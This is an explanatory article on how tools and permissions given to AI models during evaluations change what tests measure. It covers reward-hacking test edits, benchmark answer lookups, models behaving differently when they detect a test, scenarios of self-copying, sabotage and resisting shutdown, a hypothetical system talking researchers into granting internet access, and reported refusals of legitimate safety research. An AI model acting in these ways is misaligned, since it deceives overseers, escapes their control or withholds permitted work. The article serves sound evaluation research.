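# Tool access in AI evaluation: how minimal, typical and maximal conditions change what a test measures

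## What an AI system is given during a test

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what it tends to do when it has a choice. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run evaluations to compare models, to decide whether a new model is safe to release and to predict how it will behave once people use it. The result depends on both the model and what the evaluator supplies with the task, such as tools, permissions, background information, a computing budget or a network connection. Evaluators call these affordances. Two teams that test the same model with different affordances can report very different scores even if neither has made a mistake.

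Suppose that a Python library for handling dates crashes on 29 February, and that a model has to repair it without breaking anything else.

In the minimal version of this test, the evaluator pastes the bug report and the faulty file into a prompt and collects one written answer. The model cannot run the code or read the library's documentation, so it has to work out what each line will do from the text alone. If it gets a function's name wrong, the mistake will go undetected until the answer is graded.

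In a typical version of the test, the same model works on a copy of the whole project with a text editor and a shell, a command line for running programs. It can run the repaired code, read any error messages and try again, much as it could in a commercial coding assistant.

A generous version adds the documentation, a debugger that pauses the program and shows the value of every variable, and a budget large enough for dozens of attempts. If a model still fails, the cause is probably not a missing tool, though the model may lack the skill to use the tools it has.

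CeSIA's *Evaluation Design*, part of the online textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, calls these the minimal, typical and maximal affordance conditions and illustrates them with a similar coding test. Under the minimal condition, the evaluator deliberately restricts resources, for example by shortening the context or removing tools, to get a baseline for what the system can do without outside help. The typical condition reproduces the normal working environment, with basic code execution but no specialised debugger, to show the performance most users will see. Under the maximal condition, the evaluator supplies everything that might be relevant, to find out the most the system can do. The three conditions are points on a scale, and CeSIA suggests that a thorough evaluation might start with the minimal condition and add affordances step by step.

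### What counts as an affordance

CeSIA takes its definition of available affordances from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. A system's available affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that it has. The team worked at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems, and posted the preprint in January 2024 without peer review. The psychologist Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, had coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. He insisted that an affordance is relative to the animal, so a seat for an adult may not be a seat for a child. Likewise, a debugger adds little to the affordances of a model that cannot operate one.

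Sharkey and colleagues place the definition inside a causal chain. They start from an AI system's effects on the world, which are an auditor's ultimate concern, and work backwards. These effects come from the system's behaviours, meaning what it does in a particular context. Behaviours depend on the affordances available and on the system's capabilities and propensities, which are its tendencies to do one thing rather than another. Capabilities and propensities depend on the function that the trained network computes, and that function depends on how the network learned, the computing power used and the training data. Human decisions about security, deployment, the design of training runs and governance influence the whole chain.

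A test of a finished model keeps most of this chain fixed. The network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) are the same in all three versions of the leap-day task, so if the success rate changes by more than chance would explain, the cause is something the evaluator supplied. Outside the laboratory, that part of the chain changes all the time, as when a company releases the system to more people, connects it to new software, lets it learn from live interaction or loosens its guardrails. Sharkey and colleagues count all of these as changes in affordances, which is why they want auditors to review them.

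*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a guide for scoring test scenarios from 1 to 10 on what it calls action affordances. A purely advisory conversation scores 1, and a scenario that gives the model broad, direct power to act scores 10. Writable tools, communication channels, sensitive information and the freedom to act without supervision all raise the score. Raters are told to score what the scenario makes available, even if the tested model never uses it. Nobody can interpret a model's restraint without knowing what was available, because a model that sent no threatening e-mails may not have had access to e-mail.

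Some authors also separate affordances from permissions. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026), affordances are what a system has access to and permissions are what it may do. In the paper's worked example on secrecy markings in documents, withdrawing two permissions keeps the system from stamping unmarked lines as top secret. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which adopts the definition by Sharkey and colleagues, treats permissions as a way to narrow an affordance that the system needs for its job. For example, an assistant that has to send e-mail needs a mail account, but its operator might limit it to addresses inside the company.

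Counting a permission as another affordance makes a test simpler to describe. If software enforces the block, blocking use of the mail account has the same effect on what the system can do as removing the account. But a prompt that asks the model not to send mail leaves the affordance in place and tests whether the model follows instructions.

### What the evaluator sets

"Minimal" and "maximal" compress a long list of separate choices. For the leap-day task an evaluator might settle them as follows (the values are illustrative):

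| Setting | Minimal | Typical | Maximal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | none | editor and shell | editor, shell, debugger, security scanner |
| Permissions | reply in text | change the source files | change any file, install software |
| Information | bug report and one file | the whole project | the project, its documentation and old bug reports |
| Context length | short | the product's default | the longest the model accepts |
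| Tokens | 4,000 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Time | one reply | half an hour | two days |
| Attempts | one | one | fifty, of which the best counts |
| Hardware | none for the model's use | a small virtual machine | a large server |
| Network | none | a software repository only | open internet |
| Safeguards | as in the product | as in the product | off |
| Harness | a single prompt | the vendor's coding agent | software written for this model and task |

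Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and context length is the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, carries out its tool calls and manages its context. If the model can act, the evaluator usually confines it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Harness and sandbox design have their own literature. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, excluded tests of agents from its best-practice document on automated evaluation, partly because scaffolding design and sandbox configuration raise further questions of method.

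Besides affecting time and cost, computing power can give an AI system control over events. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes ways to measure how far AI agents steer research inside the companies that build them, singles out the compute that agents may allocate at their own discretion. With more of it, agents can run more and larger experiments and use more subordinate agents without a person's approval.

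Unlike the items in the other rows, safeguards limit what the system can do, so switching one off lets it do more. Sharkey and colleagues treat some safeguards as limits on affordances, such as an output filter or a rule that the system must ask a person before it runs code. They treat a refusal that the model itself produces as a propensity. For example, GPT-3.5 usually declined to write harmful content, but users who got round the refusals showed that it was able to. Disabling a filter is therefore a change to the test conditions, but an evaluator who trains the refusals away is testing a changed model.

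Some environments make everything on this list configurable. In *RSIGym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve an AI system, each run has a key that carries its permissions, and the platform checks those permissions and the run's budget on every request. The experimenter can turn off an entire service, such as model training, or leave it on and fix particular settings. The experimenter can also choose whether the agent's sandboxes can reach the internet.

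### The model and the system

A model, in the narrow sense, is a network's architecture and its weights. A system is the model plus whatever else shapes its output. Sharkey and colleagues count the developer's standing instructions, which precede every conversation, and the databases the software retrieves text from as part of the system. They argue that a system may be safe to deploy with one set of instructions and databases and unsafe with another. Their example is a model with no skill at hacking whose instructions contain the manual for a hacking tool.

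*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic LLM (a large language model that acts) as an LLM plus its harness. The harness handles work such as building prompts, calling tools and tracking state, and it loops through reasoning, action and observation until the task is done. The textbook also notes that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear once a harness is added. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, for example, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably after researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification.

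The two accounts differ on what counts as part of the system being tested. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the harness as half of the thing under study. Sharkey and colleagues treat the scaffolding program as an affordance, part of the system's surroundings, but count the prompts it feeds to the model as part of the system. Under this second account, adding documentation for the leap-day task to the standing instructions creates a different system. Putting it behind a search tool instead gives the same system a new affordance, even though the model may read the same words either way.

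The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks, uses the word "model" broadly. Under the code, one model may exist in many versions, including some with different tools or safeguards. A minimal test comes close to measuring the model in the narrow sense, while any other test measures a system that contains it.

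### Three senses of "can"

Once tools enter, the question whether a system can do something becomes ambiguous, and Sharkey and colleagues split it into three.

A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system without an internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web, even if it would browse well with one.

Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do with affordances it can obtain from its current position. Suppose GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself. With a web browser it could find an online calculator and get the sum, so six-digit addition is within reach though outside its contextual capabilities. The arithmetic is dated, but the example still shows that some affordances are valuable mainly because they lead to others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a more worrying case, in which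 a system with access to cloud accounts and credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do under some possible set of affordances, whether or not it can obtain those affordances. For example, a trained chatbot whose weights are in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has neither the contextual nor the reachable capability to do so until someone loads the weights.

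A short list of affordances can understate what a system can do. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only outside contact is a terminal for exchanging text with researchers. Its contextual capabilities would look small, but its reachable capabilities would be large if it could use the terminal to persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet. Even the most minimal test provides an affordance of this kind, because someone reads the system's answers.

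Set notation makes the relations exact. Write A for the set of affordances in a test and B(A) for the set of behaviours that a given system could produce with them. B(A) is the system's contextual capabilities. Now let A′ be a set that contains everything in A and perhaps more. Then:

if A ⊆ A′, then B(A) ⊆ B(A′).

The reason is that the system can leave the additions alone and do whatever it could do before. Next, let R(A) be the collection of all the affordance sets that the system could arrive at from A, with A itself among them. Its reachable capabilities are the union of B(X) over every X in R(A), and its absolute capabilities are the union of B(X) over every possible X. Hence

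contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute.

No evaluator can try every possible set of tools. A maximal test tries one large set, so it can show that a behaviour is among the system's absolute capabilities but not that it is missing from them. Sharkey and colleagues say behavioural tests in general have the same limit.

### More possibilities, but not always more of a behaviour

B(A) is the set of possible behaviours, and a test measures how often those behaviours occur. The containment therefore does not imply that a system with more tools will do more of everything, including harm.

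In a hypothetical example, a model tested under condition A can read the project but cannot run code or change anything outside its own answer, including the test files. It writes insecure code in 30% of runs. Under A′, it can also run its code and edit the test files. The rate of insecure code falls to 12%, because running the code exposes some flaws in time for the model to fix them. However, in 8% of runs the model alters the tests so that a bad fix passes, compared with 0% under A.

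Because A′ contains A, every behaviour possible under A is still possible under A′. The rate of one fault has fallen by more than half, while the rate of the other has risen from zero. At most 20% of runs now contain either fault, down from 30%. The system can therefore go wrong in more ways, but it goes wrong less often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how someone weighs a security hole against a falsified test.

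The model could not change the tests under A, so the 0% rate tells us nothing about whether it was inclined to. If the rate had stayed at 0% over many runs under A′, that would have been evidence of restraint.

The fall from 30% to 12% mirrors CeSIA's conjecture that a model may suggest unsafe code when it cannot run the code to check it. Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave this way, but the general point does not depend on the conjecture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that extra resources can change what a deployed system does without changing the model's parameters, and that they need not increase its harmful influence. They may be irrelevant to the task or too unreliable to use, and they may improve verification, monitoring and recovery from mistakes.

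Moving from A to the larger tool set A′ cannot lower the best success rate the system could achieve, because every strategy available with A is still available with A′. But a test measures the success of the strategy the model actually follows. A model given a debugger may use its whole budget stepping through the wrong file and score lower than it did with no tools. Evaluators try to close the gap between the best achievable result and the measured one through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, budgets or further tuning after training to make a model show the abilities it has.

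All of this assumes that one set of affordances contains the other, which is rare in practice. A new tool often replaces an old one. The maximal harness may swap the simple editor for an elaborate one with different commands, or a fixed copy of the documentation for a live web search that returns a newer version. Even adding a tool without replacing another can take something away, because the tool's description occupies context that the model could have used for the project's code. In such cases neither set contains the other, so the containment rule cannot rank them.

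*RSIGym* includes experiments that differ only in what the agent is permitted to change. In a harness-only experiment, the agent can rewrite the harness but cannot train the model. In a data-only experiment, it can train the model on data it designs, but cannot change the training settings or the harness. In a joint experiment, it can change all three. Given the same budget, the best achievable result in the joint experiment should be at least as good as in either of the narrower ones. Neither narrower experiment permits everything the other does, so only a trial can show which of them allows the better result.

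### Three purposes that pull apart

The right affordances depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes draft guidance on automated benchmarks from NIST, the American standards agency, in which evaluators first define their objectives and choose benchmarks, then run the tests, then analyse and report the results.

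Someone who wants to know which of two models is better at repairing code needs to test both under the same conditions, and it matters little if nobody works that way in practice. A software company that wants to know how many bugs a coding assistant will fix next month needs to test it with the tools, budget and safeguards it will actually have. How a rival model would perform under those conditions matters little to the company. A government that fears a well-funded attacker needs to know the most the model could do, which requires the best harness anyone can build for that particular model, a large budget and no safeguards. Those conditions will suit other models less well and will not resemble ordinary use. A single run of the leap-day task cannot answer all three questions, and a score obtained for one purpose can badly mislead people who use it for another.

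The European Code has a separate term for each concern. Internal validity, which a fair comparison needs, means that a result is accurate within the test setting. External validity means that the result can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. Model elicitation is the technical work of drawing out the full range of capabilities, propensities and affordances that someone could likely attain. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign the Code must also look beyond capabilities when they identify risks and examine other sources, including model affordances.

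In the Code, "model" means a single version of each model in comparisons, but in risk assessment it means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. A company cannot cover that range with one set of affordances, because the widely used version and the version without safeguards are different systems.

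## The case for few tools, the same for every model

Suppose that model P repairs 60 of 100 bugs with a debugger and model Q repairs 50 without one. Write S(m, t) for the score of model m with tool set t. The gap of ten bugs then splits into two parts:

S(P, debugger) − S(Q, none) = [S(P, debugger) − S(Q, debugger)] + [S(Q, debugger) − S(Q, none)].

The left-hand bracket compares the two models under equal conditions, and the right-hand bracket is the debugger's effect on Q. Without a run of Q with the debugger, nobody can tell how large either part is, and Q may even be the better model. If both models have the same tools from the start, the right-hand bracket is zero and the whole gap comes from the difference between the models.

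This argument supports equal tools rather than few tools, because it works just as well if both models have a debugger. The reasons to use few tools are that tests leak less, cost less and are easier to repeat, and that measuring what any tool adds requires a run without tools.

### What has to be equal

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) turned the demand for equal conditions into a comparability principle in its best-practice document of July 2026. The principle separates how a model generates its answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, because otherwise a strict grader can make a good model look bad.

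Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, ran into this problem while testing six models on cancer cases. GPT-5.4 graded the other five models, and Claude Opus 4.7, a stricter grader, graded GPT-5.4 so that it wouldn't grade itself. When Opus graded all six, the other five models' scores fell by 4 to 7 points, but the ranking stayed the same.

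The network supports identical scoring in every case. It is more flexible about generation, which includes the wording of the prompt and settings such as reasoning effort, and supports standardising these only when the evaluator's purpose calls for it. Testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it shows little about what the model could do with a better one.

### Leaks, cost and repetition

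Tools give a model more ways to score well without solving the task. With internet access, it can look up a benchmark's answers, and in a coding environment it may find leftover solution files. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to disable internet access where it is not essential.

Evaluators who give a model web tools have to check whether it looked up the answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on it with web tools, the company blocked websites known to discuss the exam, according to a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. A second model then read every transcript for signs that the answer came from such a site, and Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. These checks can miss cases. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026)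 lowered the with-tools score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better check had flagged three more instances of cheating. A tool-free run would not have needed even this small correction. Removing tools does not help, however, if the questions were in the model's training data.

Tools also cost money. In the part of Turk's study that used a tool, 900 runs took about 7,600 calls to the models, or more than eight per run.

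A test without tools is also easier to repeat, since another team can send the same text to the same model, whereas a web search may return different pages next month. Results can still vary, however. The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and two companies that host the same model may run it with different context lengths or numerical precision.

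### Measuring what a tool adds

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to say what a glove in a photograph was made of. The agent wrote and ran some Python code, then answered correctly. But the code only reloaded the photograph, without cropping or enlarging it, and a model with no tools also answered correctly. Someone who read only the agent's transcript might have credited the tool for the correct answer.

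To find out how often this happens, Guo and colleagues took two open-source agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which answer questions about images by writing and running code. They compared five settings:

1. In the tool-enabled setting, the agent runs as its developers released it.
2. In the tool-free setting, the same agent gets a prompt that forbids code and asks it to reason in text. If its successes depend on tools, its score should drop.
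3. A separate model, the pure-text reasoner, learns from the same pool of training data as DeepEyesV2, after another model has rewritten the tool steps as ordinary reasoning. It shows what training can achieve without teaching tool use at all.
4. In the format-only setting, the researchers take a finished tool-enabled run, keep the code that the agent wrote and blank out what the code returned. The agent then gives its final answer.
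5. In the result-only setting, they delete the code and keep what it returned.

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved without them by the tool-free agent, the pure-text reasoner or both. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These percentages slightly understate how useful the tools were, because a problem drops out of the tool-only group if either alternative happens to get it right. Guo and colleagues report the same general pattern when the tool-free agent is the only alternative they count. Thyme's figure also needs care because the agent called its tool on only 16 chart questions, compared with 7,499 for DeepEyesV2, so removing the tool could not change much.

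The questions on which an agent called a tool provide better evidence. DeepEyesV2 was right with tools and wrong without them on 9.3% of these questions, and the reverse was true on 9.4%, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

The last two settings show why simply comparing scores with tools on and off can still mislead. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1 with its tools working normally, 87.1 when it wrote the code but got nothing back, and 80.2 when it got the result without the code. Most of the apparent benefit of running code on this benchmark therefore remained when the agent never saw the output. Thyme's scores hardly changed in either setting.

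Guo and colleagues show that a correct answer after a tool call is weak evidence that the tool helped. They do not conclude that tools are useless, and both agents are small by current standards.

### A tool that helped five models out of six

Turk's clinical study supports the opposite conclusion. Turk changed one fact in a patient's chart and checked whether a model's treatment recommendations changed as they should. A model scored 0 if nothing changed, 0.5 if it acknowledged the new fact but kept its recommendations, and 1 if it updated them correctly. To compare results with and without a tool, Turk changed only the patient's surgical history, for example by deleting the record of an operation, and used up to 100 altered cases per model. In one condition the prompt contained the chart, and in the other the model had to fetch it section by section with a reading tool.

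| Model | Chart in the prompt | Chart behind the tool | Change in points | Cases better / worse with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0 | 27.3 | +20.3 | 34 / 1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 23.5 | +17.0 | 33 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.5 | 23.5 | +12.0 | 28 / 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.0 | 23.0 | +6.0 | 20 / 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.5 | 16.0 | +2.5 | 19 / 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 9 / 6 |

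GPT-5.4 read the same sections of the chart as the other models, so a failure to find the information does not explain its result. Its average also does not show that it did better on nine cases and worse on six. Its fully correct answers fell from three to none, while its partly correct answers rose from four to ten.

In the runs shown in the table, the tool gave the models no information that wasn't already in the prompt. It changed only the presentation, so that the chart arrived in short sections and the model alternated between reasoning and reading. Turk acknowledges this and proposes a further run that would give each model the retrieved text without the agent loop, which is close to Guo and colleagues' result-only setting. Until someone does that, it remains possible that the gains come from splitting up a long document, which an evaluator could do without any tool.

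The scores have another weakness. For 29 of the 49 surgery cases that medical professionals checked, at least one of them flagged the case as medically incoherent. One reason was that the altered chart gave a patient with widespread cancer an operation meant to cure it. A model that sensibly ignored such a change scored 0. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a greater tendency to act on charts that make no sense.

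### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

DeepSeek publishes DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813's scores with and without tools in one row of its results table. According to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects scores on the exam, the model got 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, at its maximum reasoning effort. The model is the same in both runs, so the 17.3-point difference comes from the change in conditions, apart from chance.

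The two totals only loosely limit how many individual questions the tools helped or hurt. Let b be the share of questions that the model got right only with tools, and c the share it got right only without them. From the table, b − c is 17.3 points. If the tools made no right answers wrong, b is 17.3. It could be as high as 57.3 if the tools corrected every wrong answer and made 40 points' worth of right answers wrong. The true value is probably much nearer 17.3, but only results for each question, like those Guo and colleagues used, could confirm that.

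Readers also can't tell from the totals which tool helped, because DeepSeek's table does not describe the tool set. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page retrieval and code execution. In the run with tools, its software also compressed the context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Some of the 7.9-point gain may therefore come from longer reasoning under the larger token budget. Another entry on LLM Reference's page has the same kinds of tools but a limit of 1 million tokens.

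The gap between the two companies' models shows why some people advocate equal conditions. Mythos Preview leads DeepSeek's model by 14.1 points without tools, but by only 4.7 when each model uses its own company's tools. DeepSeek's tools may be better, or its model may have had more to gain from looking things up. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run one model with the other's tools. Even the tool-free gap may also reflect differences in testing, because each company ran its own test.

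Rankings often don't account for this problem. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists scores that the developers announced, and ranks Gemini 3 Pro (45.8) above GPT-5.2 Thinking (45.5). A 0.3-point difference between two companies' separate tests is no reason to prefer either model. Some announcements also make it difficult to compare a model's score with a tool-free run. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in Anthropic's own table, but that number alone cannot show how much of the score came from the model's own knowledge and how much from information it looked up.

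### Equal conditions can be unfair

Two models can have the same tools without being equally used to them. DeepEyesV2 lost about eight points on ChartQA when its own code was removed from the record, while Thyme lost almost nothing. Guo and colleagues did not test a common harness that replaced both agents' usual way of calling tools, but their results suggest it might handicap DeepEyesV2 more.

Defenders can answer that this is a reason to use fewer tools, since every model can read a text prompt. If a test needs a tool, the evaluator can keep its function the same and translate the calls into the format each company's models use, as Turk did. That removes the most obvious unfairness, but models will still differ in how much practice they had in training.

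A test without tools isn't neutral either. Guo and colleagues warn that their tool-free setting is unlike anything the agents were trained for. When they took DeepEyesV2's tools away, its score fell from 41.5 to 33.1 on TreeBench, a test of understanding real-world images, but rose from 814 to 866 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images.

Some settings can't be made equal. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out the temperature setting, so an evaluator cannot fix one temperature for that model and its rivals. Models also have different safeguards, even when the questions are the same. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still scored 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. An evaluator can at least report refusals separately from wrong answers.

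The objection about prompts is harder to answer. If one wording suits model P and confuses model Q, using it for both makes the test unfair to Q. The best reply is to give each model the same amount of prompt tuning instead of the same wording, using practice questions that do not count towards the score. But this lets some elicitation into the minimal test, and the result then depends partly on the evaluator's skill at tuning.

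A model can do worse once it has tools, so its minimal score is not necessarily its lowest. DeepEyesV2 did worse on OCRBench with the tools it was released with, and GPT-5.4 mini did worse on 13 of Turk's cases with the chart-reading tool. Defenders of minimal testing can still use the minimal score as a baseline to measure how much adding tools raises or lowers results.

Turk's table shows a more serious problem with the minimal test, which is supposed to be best at comparing models. Of the six models, Grok 4.20 ranked first with the chart in the prompt but fourth with the tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth to first. All the models were tested under the same conditions each time, so equal conditions alone do not settle which model is better. A hospital that plans to let a model retrieve patient records itself would learn more from the ranking with the tool, provided every model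 had the same tool.

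## The case for the tools the system has in real use

When a developer repairs the leap-day bug with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the product opens the session with lengthy standing instructions, describes its own tools to the model and inserts reminders as the work goes on. The argument from external validity is that an evaluator who wants to know how the model will behave for that developer has good reason to supply the same instructions and tools.

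Giving a model the tools it has in real use matters more when testing propensities than when testing skills. A model without its usual shell will repair fewer bugs, and the evaluator can easily see why. But a model that notices something artificial about its tools may conclude that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently, perhaps better than it would in real use. If it then doesn't tamper with the test files, the evaluator can't tell whether it was honest or behaved well only because it suspected a test.

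### How an automated auditor makes up tools

Many tests of propensity now run on Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025. One language model, the auditor, reads a short description of the behaviour to look for, called a seed instruction. It writes the standing instructions for the target (the model under test), defines some tools for it and plays the user. Whenever the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the reply. For example, if the target calls a tool to run a software project's tests, no tests run, and the auditor writes a realistic-looking test report. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. At the end, a third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

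This makes it easy to stage almost any situation, including ones that would be unsafe to arrange in reality. But the auditor has to invent a whole working environment and keep it consistent. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that, without enough guidance, the auditor could define suspiciously convenient tools, write replies that looked obviously fake and play an unconvincing user.

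A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a more realistic harness by intercepting the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers. The team used these requests to work out which tools Claude Code has and how it manages context, then gave Petri a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt (the standing instructions) to match. The auditor still made up the tools' replies.

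To check the result, the researchers took records of their institute's work with Claude Code, had a model summarise the task in each, and ran the same tasks through the new harness. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The models were much better at spotting tests when the simulated task was sensitive, and they did so reliably, often on the grounds that the stakes were higher than in ordinary coding. The target in these scenarios was a research assistant inside an AI company. Its work might be to make another model less inclined to preserve itself or report wrongdoing, and it could sabotage that work by doing it badly. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish task-driven awareness, which comes from the job itself, from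 environment-driven awareness, which comes from things like odd tool replies and is the only kind that better tools can reduce.

The tests produced no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. That is some evidence of good behaviour, but it would be stronger if the models had taken the scenarios for real work. The pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

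One finding did hold in real use. Both models often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and the team twice saw Sonnet 4.5 refuse to help with their actual research. In one case, a researcher using Claude Code wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher added a file to the project explaining why the work mattered. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even then. These two anecdotes show that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation, though they can't establish a rate.

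### Realism win rate

A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting how often it mentions one gives only a lower limit on evaluation awareness. Asking a model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test can overestimate it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as tests.

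Their alternative is the realism win rate. Take one audit transcript e and N transcripts of real use, d₁ to d_N. Show a judge model the pairs (e, d₁), (e, d₂) and so on, tell it that one of each pair is a test, and ask which looks more realistic. Then

realism win rate of e = (pairs in which the judge picks e) ÷ N.

A score of 0% means the judge always identifies the audit. A judge that could only guess would produce a score of 50%, although individual real sessions can score well above or below that because some real work looks stranger than the rest. The measure tests whether a model can spot a test when asked, so it probably overstates how often the model notices one unprompted.

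Kissane and colleagues used the measure to see what happens when the auditor works with real material. They filled a folder with system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual use, indexed it, and gave the auditor tools to search and copy from it. They then ran 50 audits, ten for each of five scenarios about reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the user did not intend. In each scenario, the user asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass.

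With standard Petri the average win rate was 4.6%. With the folder it was 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge.

Kissane and colleagues ran a separate, more open-ended reward-hacking scenario to see which clues gave audits away. They studied the judge's reasoning in cases where it had correctly identified the audit. Without the folder of real material, the judge often said the audit looked too clean. With the folder, it said this much less often, and it also mentioned unrealistic users and artificial pressure less. Mentions of inconsistent tool results rose slightly, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

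The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more, but with wide error bars. Realism may still matter for this test, because the judge still identified the audit in about two pairs out of three. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only once it is almost certain where it is, and their experiment did not come close to producing that level of certainty.

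In a higher-stakes scenario, the situation was a stronger clue than the tools that this was a test. The target learned that a newer model was about to replace it, and it could stop the shutdown. With the real material alone, the win rate stayed near 0%. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%.

### Running the target inside the real product

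An evaluator can run the target inside a real product instead of imitating one. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues do this with a version of Petri called DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness). The target runs inside Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, and DISH intercepts the traffic between the product and the model. The target receives the product's real system prompt, tool definitions and reminders.

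The tools in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* still return mostly simulated results. According to its documentation, the auditor intercepts the target's tool calls and makes up the results, except for those of planning and bookkeeping tools, which run normally. The auditor can also rewrite the notes about the working environment that the product adds to the conversation. Petri Dish therefore reproduces the tool descriptions of the typical condition, but the target can't use the tools to change a file.

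Ahlqvist and colleagues tried DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each. The judge was always another copy of the target.

| Target | Product | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, DISH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 0.1% | 3% |
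| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Four of the five models still identified the audit at least 97% of the time, so putting them inside the real product achieved little. But most of the scenarios were dramatic, giving the target a chance to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage a competitor. The shutdown experiment gives good reason to expect that such tasks look like tests whatever tools the target has.

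The team also re-created 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions. The auditor started from the real user's first message, and the judge compared the result with the original session. DISH improved the win rate for three of four models, but for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither DISH nor a second method, described below, reached 20%. With the task held constant, the remaining clues must come from the environment, and the made-up tool results are an obvious candidate.

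DISH had a small and mixed effect on behaviour. Petri's judge gives each transcript a "concerning" score for misaligned behaviour in general, which Ahlqvist and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 1. Under DISH, the score rose slightly for most models, with the largest rise for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.31 to 0.41. It fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models mentioned being in a test about as often with DISH as without it. Since they had tools in both conditions, these figures don't show whether access to tools itself changes misconduct.

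### When the scenario changes along with the realism

The second method, critique refinement, revises each of the auditor's moves before the auditor makes it. The auditor drafts the move, a copy of the target criticises the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. Another copy of the target then picks the more realistic of the draft and the revision. In the main experiment, the auditor developed four drafts in parallel, each through two rounds of criticism, and the four winning versions were then compared in a knockout tournament to select one.

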